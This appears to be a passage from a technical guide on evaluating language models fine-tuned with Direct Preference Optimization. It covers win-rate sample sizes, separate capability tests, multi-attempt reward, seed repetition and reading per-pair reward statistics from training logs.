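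**Judging preference.** Detecting a small difference in win rate takes many prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a fixed-margin method with DPO and found a win rate of 50.5 per cent on 400 prompts, with an interval from 45.6 to 55.4. With 800 prompts, the interval was still 47.2 to 53.9. Another method, γ-PO, lost to DPO on the 400-prompt test, with a win rate of 47.3 per cent, but beat it on the 800-prompt test, with 54.6 per cent. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 2,400 prompts, so it makes sense to screen checkpoints with a few hundred and use the rest to compare the two or three best.

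**Testing capabilities.** A model can lose a skill without its preference score showing the loss, so each important skill needs a separate test and result. Yuan's experiment is a good example: it set the largest acceptable loss in advance, confirmed that no test prompt appeared word for word in the training data, and reported the lowest meaningful score for each task, which was 20 per cent for routing because there are only five labels. Format errors should be scored separately from wrong answers so that a change of style isn't mistaken for a lost skill. The tests should also use the same numerical precision as the deployed model.

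If reinforcement learning will follow, scoring a single answer per prompt isn't enough, because a model can improve its typical answer while losing good answers that later training could have reinforced. *Thomson* therefore also measured the reward attainable with several attempts. DPO improved the results there at every number of attempts tested.

**Repeating over seeds.** This step takes the most compute because each seed needs its own training run. Yuan's extraction results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across eight seeds. With that spread, a 90 per cent interval for the average change extends 1.5 points either side with eight seeds, 3.8 with three and about 10 with two. Three seeds could show that a loss is smaller than 5 points only if the average loss were about 1 point or less. Two would be nearly useless for this, though they could still reveal a loss as large as the one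 in routing.

**Preferred and dispreferred rewards.** These rewards show how much each response contributed to the margin, but their averages can hide changes in individual pairs. An average preferred reward of zero could mean that no pair has changed, or that half have risen by 2 and half have fallen by 2. To address this, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* proposes identifying the pairs whose preferred response has not become less likely and whose dispreferred response has not become more likely. Calculating the share of such pairs takes almost no extra computation, because the software already computes the likelihoods. The share describes how the margin grew and may help explain a bad result, but tests of the model's own answers should take priority over it.

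The log is most useful before this testing begins, when a developer can use it to discard runs that never left a loss of 0.693, started with the wrong reference model or suddenly lost several units of preferred likelihood per token, without generating or judging any answers. The benchmark results of Mahadik's group suggest that testing all the remaining configurations after about a third of the training can eliminate the weakest ones, leaving more compute for repeated seeds.
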